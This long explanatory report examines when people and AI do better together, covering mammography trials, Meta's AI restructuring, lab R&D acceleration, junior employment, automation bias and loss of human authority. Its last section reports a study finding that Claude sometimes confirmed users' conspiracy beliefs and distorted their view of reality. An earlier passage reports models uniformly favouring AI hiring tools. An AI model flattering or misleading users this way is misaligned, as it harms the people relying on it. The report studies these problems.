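Screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. The second row of the table counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They are often aggressive, so a rise would have been a serious warning. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could be chance. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent and narrowly did, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or, as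 Sánchez points out, how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

The immediate effect on radiologists may be a lighter workload. In a statement quoted by AJMC, a health-care publication, Gommers said the results might justify using AI to achieve this and to free them for other clinical tasks. Breast radiologists are in short supply in Sweden, and many regions have begun to introduce the system, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A health service with enough radiologists could respond to the same result by training fewer of them.

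MASAI can't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, because at least one radiologist read every examination. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also tested the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results counted as no worse than two radiologists under the trial's rules. Taken at face value, the remaining radiologist raised the number of cancers found by about 6 per cent, though the margins of error overlap. That gain would be small in most kinds of work, but it would matter a great deal to the women whose cancers would otherwise be missed.

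### When mixed groups win

In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review from July 2026, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They conclude that people and AI do better together only if the two make different mistakes, and if people follow the AI when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong.

The pooled diagnoses met the first condition and did not need to meet the second, because a formula weighed them. People judging hotel reviews seem not to have met the second, which is hard even for experts. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained to use AI.

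In their review, Hemmatian and colleagues also expect results to depend on how people fit into a group. They offer a conjecture for researchers to test: when one person directs many AI agents, output grows with the number of agents, but that person has to do all the checking and will catch a smaller share of the mistakes. If they are right, experiments with one person and one AI will tend to overstate what people can contribute to organisations that run dozens of AI agents.

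The review also warns that much of the evidence comes from small, short studies in laboratories or with prototypes. The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day, and the advertising task took less than an hour. Over several months, people might learn when to trust a system, or they might stop checking it and lose the skill to do so. MASAI is an exception, as a large trial within a national screening programme, but its radiologists used the same version of the AI throughout. The review calls for studies that follow groups of people and AI over time in real workplaces.

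### Whether the person's contribution lasts

Nearly all these experiments used models that much stronger ones had replaced by late 2026. To see why this matters, suppose a person checks 1,000 answers from an AI, corrects 30 per cent of its mistakes and wrongly changes 2 per cent of its right answers.

| Right answers from the AI alone | Mistakes the person corrects | Right answers the person spoils | Right answers together |
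|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 16 | 844 |
| 900 | 30 | 18 | 912 |
| 950 | 15 | 19 | 946 |
| 990 | 3 | 20 | 973 |

If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers, the person helps only while *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *sa*. With these figures, the person stops helping once the AI is right about 94 per cent of the time. This happens even though the person is as good at the job as before, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. The pair's score still rises as the AI improves, so a study that compared the pair only with people working alone would report growing success.

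The shares could change. People may overrule a system less often as they see it improve, which would reduce the damage. The mistakes that remain may be easy for people to notice, such as a diagnosis that makes no sense for the patient, or they may be the hardest to notice.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent, but both versions gave that score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The program therefore got better at finding the cancers that radiologists already found, but not the ones they missed. The share of detected cancers outside its top category halved, which leaves fewer for a radiologist to catch where the program does not. This was a retrospective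 study of one program, but it suggests that an AI can improve without becoming a better complement to radiologists.

Doctors would also have less to add to mixed groups of doctors and models as the models improved. The best model in the 2025 study left the correct diagnosis off its list in about 34 per cent of cases. If a doctor could supply a third of those missing diagnoses, the doctor would help in about 11 per cent of all cases. If a newer model missed only 6 per cent and the doctor could still supply a third, the doctor would help in 2 per cent.

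People probably had more room to contribute in more open-ended work, at least until recently. Bove (2026) reports in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* that, in MIT's tests on text-based workplace tasks, AI alone never had more than a 50 per cent chance of producing work that experienced raters considered superior. But the success rate for merely usable work was rising by up to 11 points a year, so even a large gap might not last long.

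On this evidence, the advantage of combining people and AI is likely to be temporary when both judge the same information and one of them must choose a single answer, as happened in chess. It should last longer when the person contributes something the AI can't, for example by examining the patient or operating the colonoscope, although another machine could eventually do that work.

To show that complementarity lasts, researchers would have to repeat one experiment with each new generation of models. Each round would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on new cases of similar difficulty that the models could not have seen in training. It should also test two people working together with AI, to measure what a colleague still adds. Participants would need months to get used to each system, and researchers would have to look for a good way of working with it, since the two GPT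 trials suggest that how people use AI can make a large difference.

The researchers would also have to count how many of the AI's mistakes people corrected and how many of its right answers they changed to wrong ones. If complementarity lasts, the pair should stay ahead of the AI alone over several generations of AI, even as the AI's score rises. If the pair's lead shrinks with each generation, the partnership is probably temporary, even if the pair's results look good.

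Such a study would have to be much larger than most studies so far, because the differences get smaller as the models improve. Fifty doctors with six cases each provide at most 300 answers. If a doctor and the AI together were right one percentage point more often than the AI alone, the difference would be three answers, which chance could easily produce.

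## What happened inside companies and laboratories, 2025 and 2026

Experiments on what a person adds to one task don't settle how many people a company should employ. In January 2026 the leaders of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to have AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do much of their employees' daily work. By the end of May they had dismissed a tenth of the staff and cancelled a second round of layoffs.

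### Project OT at Meta

At a retreat in Hawaii, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior managers devised a plan to replace staff with AI, called Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), revealed the plan, drawing on internal documents, recordings and interviews with more than 20 people. Small groups of "talent-dense" staff would oversee AI agents. According to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026), a group might have only two or three engineers and a designer, all with the job title "builder". An internal tool also sorted employees into categories such as "Irreplaceable Talent", which suggests that Meta was trying to work out whose departure would hurt it most.

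Meta executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent. Arise TV reports that Meta later said this figure came from scenarios for individual teams and did not apply to the whole company. The layoffs would come in two rounds, in May and November. One human-resources executive expected them to be at least as large as Meta's cuts of about 25 per cent three years earlier. The company would also close vacancies and push out people it considered poor performers.

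In April Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents to do office work. Many employees were already convinced the company meant to replace them. In Meta's half-yearly staff survey, the favourable score fell from 74 to 55 per cent. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that some employees confronted the technology chief, and TechSpot describes attempts to organise.

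On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off the layoffs planned for November. The first round went ahead hours later, on 20 May, and about 8,000 people lost their jobs. Another 7,000 were to move to teams working on AI, a source told NPR (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, Michigan Public, 2026). Zuckerberg then wrote that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. Meta paused the tracking program and let some of the reassigned staff return to their old teams. If the two rounds together would have removed a quarter of the workforce, or about 20,000 people, cancelling the second may have spared roughly 12,000 jobs, at least for the time being.

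### Why Meta cancelled the second round

Figures that Reuters obtained from Meta's internal posts suggest that the agents increased code output much more than finished improvements. Code changes to the company's internal platforms rose by 220 per cent, while new or improved features rose by 36 per cent and technical incidents by 40 per cent.

If a team loses 60 per cent of its people, each remaining person must produce 2.5 times as much to keep output the same. Code changes had risen to 3.2 times their earlier level, so the plan looked feasible by that measure, but features had risen to only 1.36 times theirs. If AI caused that whole increase and staff numbers had stayed the same, Meta could have kept up its old output with about a quarter fewer people. The agents were less useful than the plan required, but they may well have been useful enough to justify a smaller cut.

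Incidents at Meta rose slightly faster than features, but incidents per code change fell by more than half, so the figures don't show that the new code was worse. The company was making more than twice as many changes for each feature it finished.

A comment on an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests one reason why the amount of code written can be a misleading measure of useful output. Suppose programmers spend half their time writing code and the other half on work that every piece of code also requires, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Even if writing code took no time, they could only double their useful output. A company whose code output more than triples is probably automating some of that other work, skipping it or writing code it doesn't need.

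*Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) notes that Reuters did not establish why Zuckerberg dropped the second round. In July he acknowledged that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as expected, which supports the technical explanation, although he still hoped for more benefit within three to six months. The concessions after the layoffs support the other explanation, since they addressed employees' complaints.

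Technical disappointment was probably a more important cause of Meta's retreat than the revolt. The revolt did not save the 8,000 people who lost their jobs the next morning, and it had force partly because Meta still needed its engineers. If two or three builders with agents really could have done a whole team's work, the company would have had less reason to worry about how the rest felt and might not have backed down. This makes it hard to separate the effect of resistance from that of the engineers' bargaining power.

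The first round of layoffs also doesn't show that agents had replaced 8,000 people. In March, SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) reported that Meta wanted the layoffs partly to offset the cost of its AI infrastructure. The company plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure this year. Even if each employee cost $500,000 a year, dismissing 8,000 would save only $4 billion, about 3 per cent of that sum, though the saving might still please investors.

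### The laboratories that build the agents

The companies that develop AI offer better evidence of what agents can do. They get the strongest models first, their staff know how to use them, and much of their work is software. If these companies still need people, most other offices probably do too.

AI generated 75 per cent of new code at Google in 2026, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Human developers then reviewed it. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* stated that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both figures can be true because a person can direct a change without writing any of it. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from one sentence of instructions to a day of rewriting, so the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure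 how much work people did.

The same report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. Some parts of the work had been automated, but the whole process was not noticeably faster, as Gans and Goldfarb's model of linked steps would predict. Yet on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI could be contributing a good deal without speeding up progress, if progress would otherwise have slowed. It's also possible that things changed within a few weeks, or that Kavukcuoglu's claims in an interview were less cautious than those in a safety report.

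Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have sped up more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

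Staff opinions are also inconclusive. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a survey of its own staff in an earlier risk report. It cited the small sample, the survey's wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Some technical work now needs few people. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Hemmatian and colleagues conjectured that a person who directs many agents will catch a smaller share of their mistakes. That mattered less in this project because proof-checking software tested every step of the reasoning. A researcher who supervised dozens of agents writing market analyses would have no comparable software to check their work.

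Agents have done worse at coming up with research ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published in a paper the agents had not seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. This early version of the test compared agents with a single human invention, and an average new idea might be easier to match.

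Scientists in other fields also report work piling up at the stages AI doesn't speed up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. The study came largely from Google, which sells AI, and people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them. Still, the backlog suggests laboratories with better AI may want more people to run experiments, at least until machines can run them too.

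### How fast the boundary is moving

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Its researchers give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

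They estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. If that continued until November 2027, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At that rate, a company's plan to reorganise around current agents would be out of date within a year. Meta's disappointment with agents in early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what agents will be able to do in 2028.

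A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks that would take a person about three days, so an employer cannot hand over such a task and forget about it. If a project consisted of three such tasks and one failure ruined it, the model would complete about one project in eight. It would do much better on shorter tasks. People then contribute by dividing the project up, noticing failures and trying again, which takes less labour than doing the work but still requires somebody who understands it.

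The tasks also differ from most office work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the use of an earlier version of the measure to predict that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings fit Christiano's point that training works best when results are quick to measure.

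The boundary is moving fast where results are easy to check and more slowly elsewhere. That may be bad for beginners, because employers tend to give them work that a senior colleague can check quickly.

### Fewer openings for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied what has happened to beginners, using monthly records for millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work generative AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top and jobs such as nursing aide near the bottom.

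After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the occupations most exposed to AI. It held steady or grew among older workers in those occupations and among young workers in less exposed ones. The first version of the study that found this, from August 2025, estimated a relative decline of 13 per cent for the young, exposed group after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. An update that November raised the estimate to 16 per cent. Pay barely changed. Employment fell most where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and fell less or not at all where they use it to help with their own work.

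Other events around the same time may have contributed to the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. The Stanford economists found much the same pattern when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. Their comparison within firms removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally, but not of a shock that makes a firm cut its junior analysts and keep its junior cleaners, or of a decision to move the analysts' work abroad. AI plausibly caused at least part of the decline, but the payroll records aren't enough to determine how much.

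*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) used CVs and job advertisements covering about 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to bring generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came from slower hiring rather than more departures. Firms that advertise such jobs may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, but German factories similarly cut jobs through slower hiring when they installed robots.

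The age limits in the Stanford study make this kind of loss easy to misread. The study stops counting workers in the group when they turn 26, so employers could reduce the group to zero in four years by hiring no one new, without dismissing anybody.

### Call centres in rich and poor countries

Customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and the number of people employed in it has begun to fall worldwide. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs estimated that the number of call centre workers had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less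 pay.

An earlier study shows how a tool that helps each worker can also reduce the number of workers a company needs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and beginners gained most. If customers have the same number of problems as before, a company needs about 13 per cent fewer staff when they work 15 per cent faster. Demand for cloth rose when it became cheaper, but few people will contact customer support more often because it answers faster.

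The Philippines, which has one of the world's largest call centre industries, seems to contradict the global trend. The industry's association says that contact centres and other outsourcing firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, November 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure includes work other than answering calls. Both reports could also be right if companies in rich countries are sending more of their remaining calls to lower-wage countries. The Philippines would then gain from the first stage of automation but be badly exposed to a later one, as hand-loom weavers were after machines took over spinning.

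Some employers have also found that they replaced too many people. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that cutting costs had reduced quality, and the company began to recruit people again. It could recruit quickly because plenty of people still knew how to do the work.

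### Managers with fifty people, and workers with agents

Companies have been removing managers too, although AI is often not the main reason. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Google had cut the number of managers in charge of small teams by 35 per cent in a year, and that many of them had stayed on in jobs where they no longer managed anyone. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division that October, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", according to Fortune (2025). Executives were arguing that smaller teams need less coordination long before they had AI agents.

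The average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, according to Gallup. If the number of workers stayed the same, that increase would mean about 10% fewer managers. The average can rise because a few managers take on very large teams, so the increase doesn't mean that most managers' jobs changed.

Meta went much further in the engineering unit it set up to support its AI models. eWeek's *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate* reported in the spring that some groups there could have up to 50 engineers for each manager. A manager who spent half an hour a week with each of 50 people would need 25 hours, compared with five hours for a team of ten. Any help managers got from AI did not make up for the attention their engineers lost. Paul's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* reported that employees complained,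 and that Zuckerberg admitted mistakes and promised to scale back the large teams.

Such cases are too few to show that AI is replacing middle managers in general. Executives' explanations for job cuts are also weak evidence. Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, and the payments company Block cut nearly half its staff the following month. Technology executives have said that better AI tools are one reason they can manage with smaller teams, but an executive who has hired too many people or needs money for data centres would rather talk about AI than about those problems.

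While some managers disappear, other employees are starting to manage AI systems. *Humans in the Loop*, a study of more than fifty companies, which MIT published in April 2026, describes roles shifting from doing the work to supervising AI systems that do it. Google's developers also now review AI-written code that they would once have written themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff first wrote all their code themselves, then copied short pieces from a chatbot, and later had agents write and edit whole files.

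This change can leave headcount the same, which is why employment figures don't show it. It can also make experienced workers more valuable and beginners less valuable, because checking a contract or a program usually takes more knowledge than drafting a simple one. Companies would then keep their senior staff and hire fewer juniors, as the payroll records suggest they are doing. But the senior staff learned to check such work by doing it, so these companies may eventually run short of people who can check it.

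### Employment across the economy

None of this was visible in national employment figures by the summer of 2025. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025), a study by Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how far the mix of American occupations had shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix had shifted about one percentage point more than it did in the same length of time after the internet began to spread, and some of that shift had started before ChatGPT existed. The study found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole.

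Danish records show a similar result for the occupations most likely to show an effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1 per cent.

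These results are compatible with the Stanford study. Suppose young workers in the most exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of all workers. If their number falls by 16 per cent, the country loses about one job in 300, or fewer if some of them find other work. A national survey could easily miss a loss that small, and a study of existing workers' pay could miss it completely, because the people affected are those employers did not hire.

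The bigger limitation is that the data are old. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot, and the American figures end when the best public models could complete tasks of only an hour or two. Both studies are good evidence that chatbots did not quickly displace large numbers of workers, but they provide little evidence about agents that complete half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

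## Who decides when a person signs off on an AI's work

Employment records don't show whether a manager studies every case or approves whatever appears on the screen. The job title and salary are the same, but only a manager who studies the cases has real authority over the decisions. As more people move from doing work to supervising AI, there will be more jobs in which the person could be doing either.

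### How a summary shapes a decision

A lending committee rarely reads a borrower's accounts. An analyst reads them and reports that the borrower is sound, without mentioning that two of the figures looked doubtful. The committee must then either trust the report or repeat the work. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on only the conclusions. They saw that it gives influence to whoever does the summarising, whatever that person's rank.

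This influence should be greatest when a situation is hard to interpret. *Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making* found that people who bring information in from outside had more influence when an organisation's tasks and surroundings were more uncertain. An AI system that reads every application or complaint as it arrives is in a similar position.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager loses control by approving proposals without studying them. A manager can also lose control through uncertainty absorption, even if she studies everything she receives, because she may not know what never reached her.

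### Five hundred applicants and one manager

Suppose 500 people apply for a job. An AI system scores the applications and sends a manager the five with the highest scores, each with a one-paragraph summary. She interviews those five applicants and picks one. She has a good reason to use the system, because reading all 500 applications at six minutes each would take her 50 hours, while reading five takes half an hour.

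She can pick any of the five, turn them all down or ask for more names. If she wrote the criteria, she also influenced the list. But she can't pick any of the other 495, and she can't tell from the five whether the system left out someone she would have preferred. Suppose she likes to hire people who have changed careers, and the system marks them down for lack of experience. She will see none of them and may assume that none applied.

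A rough way to measure each party's share of the decision is to count how many times it halves the field. The system cuts 500 applicants to five, which takes between six and seven halvings, and the person picks one of the five, which takes a little over two, so the system does about three quarters of the narrowing. That overstates the system's influence if many applicants are plainly unsuitable. If 400 of them lack a licence the job requires, anybody would have rejected them, and the system does about two thirds of the remaining narrowing.

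Three measurements would help to show how much the manager really decides. The figures are invented.

| Measurement | Result in the example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate (how often she rejects the system's first choice) | 10 hires in 100 | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive manager |
| Time per case | 30 minutes for five applications | Careful reading of a misleading summary changes little |
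| Share of options never seen | 495 of 500, or 99% | Many of the 495 may be unsuitable |

The employer could learn more by adding five randomly chosen rejected applicants to each shortlist, without telling the manager which they are. The five are only about 1 per cent of the rejected applicants, so if she hires one of them for one vacancy in ten, the system must be rejecting an average of at least ten people per vacancy whom she would have preferred to everyone it shortlisted. Her override rate could not have revealed this, because it covers only the applicants she saw.

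### Recruiters who feel in control

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025 for *Resume-ing Control* and found something close to this example. Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions, but many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, to screen CVs, and to summarise interviews.

One recruiter used an AI agent that approved about 15 per cent of applicants, and could "almost blindly" move those applicants on to an interview. The recruiter still felt in control, because the agent followed instructions and a human remained responsible. Another recruiter pasted AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but people very rarely looked at them, so the AI had absorbed uncertainty for both the recruiter and the manager.

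Surati and colleagues sought out recruiters who used AI, so their interviews can't show how common these habits are. The interviews do show that a person's sense of being in charge is poor evidence of real authority. Several recruiters had little choice about using AI because their employers had made it a company goal. Some responded to a flood of AI-polished applications by relying more on gut feeling and "culture fit", which restores some human influence but could easily make hiring less fair.

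The same system may also screen applicants for many employers. If four employers each independently reject half their applicants, about 6 applicants in 100 will be rejected by all four, but this rises to 50 in 100 if the employers rely on identical scores and standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million real applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's AI. The AI labelled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer made the decision. Of the people who made four applications, 10 per cent were rejected every time, more than independent decisions would produce.

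Some of that excess could reflect weak applicants, who would do badly with any four employers. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier study of 83,000 applications sent to large American firms, but those applicants were invented and had broadly similar qualifications, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation. The study of real applications also found that 26 per cent of Black applicants had applied for jobs where the AI recommended Black candidates at less than four fifths of the rate for the most favoured group. A manager who sees only the recommended candidates for one vacancy would have little chance of noticing either pattern.

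An employer unsure about such a tool should probably not ask a chatbot for advice. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on workplace questions and found that their answers uniformly favoured using AI in hiring.

### When people follow advice they could reject

People may defer to an AI even when they can see all the options. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people a simulated hiring task. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or even-handed advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this happened whether the AI preferred white or non-white candidates.

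The researchers had made the competing candidates about equally well qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. This makes their behaviour more reasonable than it first appears, since any advice can help break a tie. It also means a biased system could change who gets hired without a manager making an obviously bad choice. Some participants followed the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant.

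Convenience also affects whether people object. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any mistake they flagged. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught mistakes more reliably than people who liked it. Many offices also make objecting harder than agreeing, because a manager can approve a recommendation with one click but must write a justification to reject it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that organisational rules of this kind can give a machine's output authority.

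Automation bias is the habit of relying too much on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that one way to measure it is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement after getting wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, but its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

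People can also trust a machine too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this error in an experiment with 373 participants. An organisation that simply rewarded staff for overruling AI could therefore make its decisions worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends counting both kinds of error. It also cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong.

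Most of these experiments lasted minutes and involved people unfamiliar with the job. In real offices, reviewers also face a large and steady volume of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that case-by-case approval is the strongest form of human control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. When an agent takes thousands of small actions during a long task, nobody can approve each one. The paper proposes varying supervision with the stakes, so that people approve the most serious decisions individually and look for exceptions among the rest.

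*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Ben Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. That does not seem to happen everywhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool but later drifted back towards their old habits. The judges kept real authority, though they may not have used it well.

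A firm may have its own reasons to let people make real decisions. Espinal Maya describes an economic model in which a firm lets an employee make a decision even though an AI would decide better, because people who expect the AI to decide put less effort into forming a judgement. The firm would have less reason to do this once it no longer needed the employee's judgement.

### Losing the skill to object

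People who are free to overrule an AI still need the skill to know when they should. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres, which began using AI to spot growths at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI before and after that change. In the three months before it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after it, the rate was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

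That is a fall of about a fifth, and the margin of error for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. If regular use of AI caused it, doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies became noticeably worse at working unaided within months.

But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Trials usually find that such software raises detection, so something besides lost skill, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients, probably explains part of the fall. A better study would randomly choose which doctors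 use AI and regularly test all of them without it.

People can lose a skill and still keep control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sailors who no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but still choose where to go. People lose real authority when they needed the lost skill to check the machine or to understand the choice. For example, a doctor who can no longer recognise a growth unaided can't catch one that the software misses. Surati and colleagues found signs of a similar loss among recruiters, especially junior ones, who may never learn to assess applicants without a summary.

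### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In a study published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues also looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition is narrower than the loss of resources or influence.

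To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated the rest for three risks: that Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over decisions that depended on the user's values. In tests, over 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. This is a fairly loose standard, since one step can separate a moderate risk from a severe one.

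Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would produce 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

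These figures mostly measure potential harm. The researchers found signs that people had actually adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had taken actions they regretted in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, risky ones received more approval than average and became more common during 2025. The cause of the increase is unclear, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

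The study covers individuals in single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over firms or governments. But Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this study and the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, and the study proposes a link. It argues that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they could displace people working without AI. Important work would then drift away from what people want while people still appeared to be doing it.

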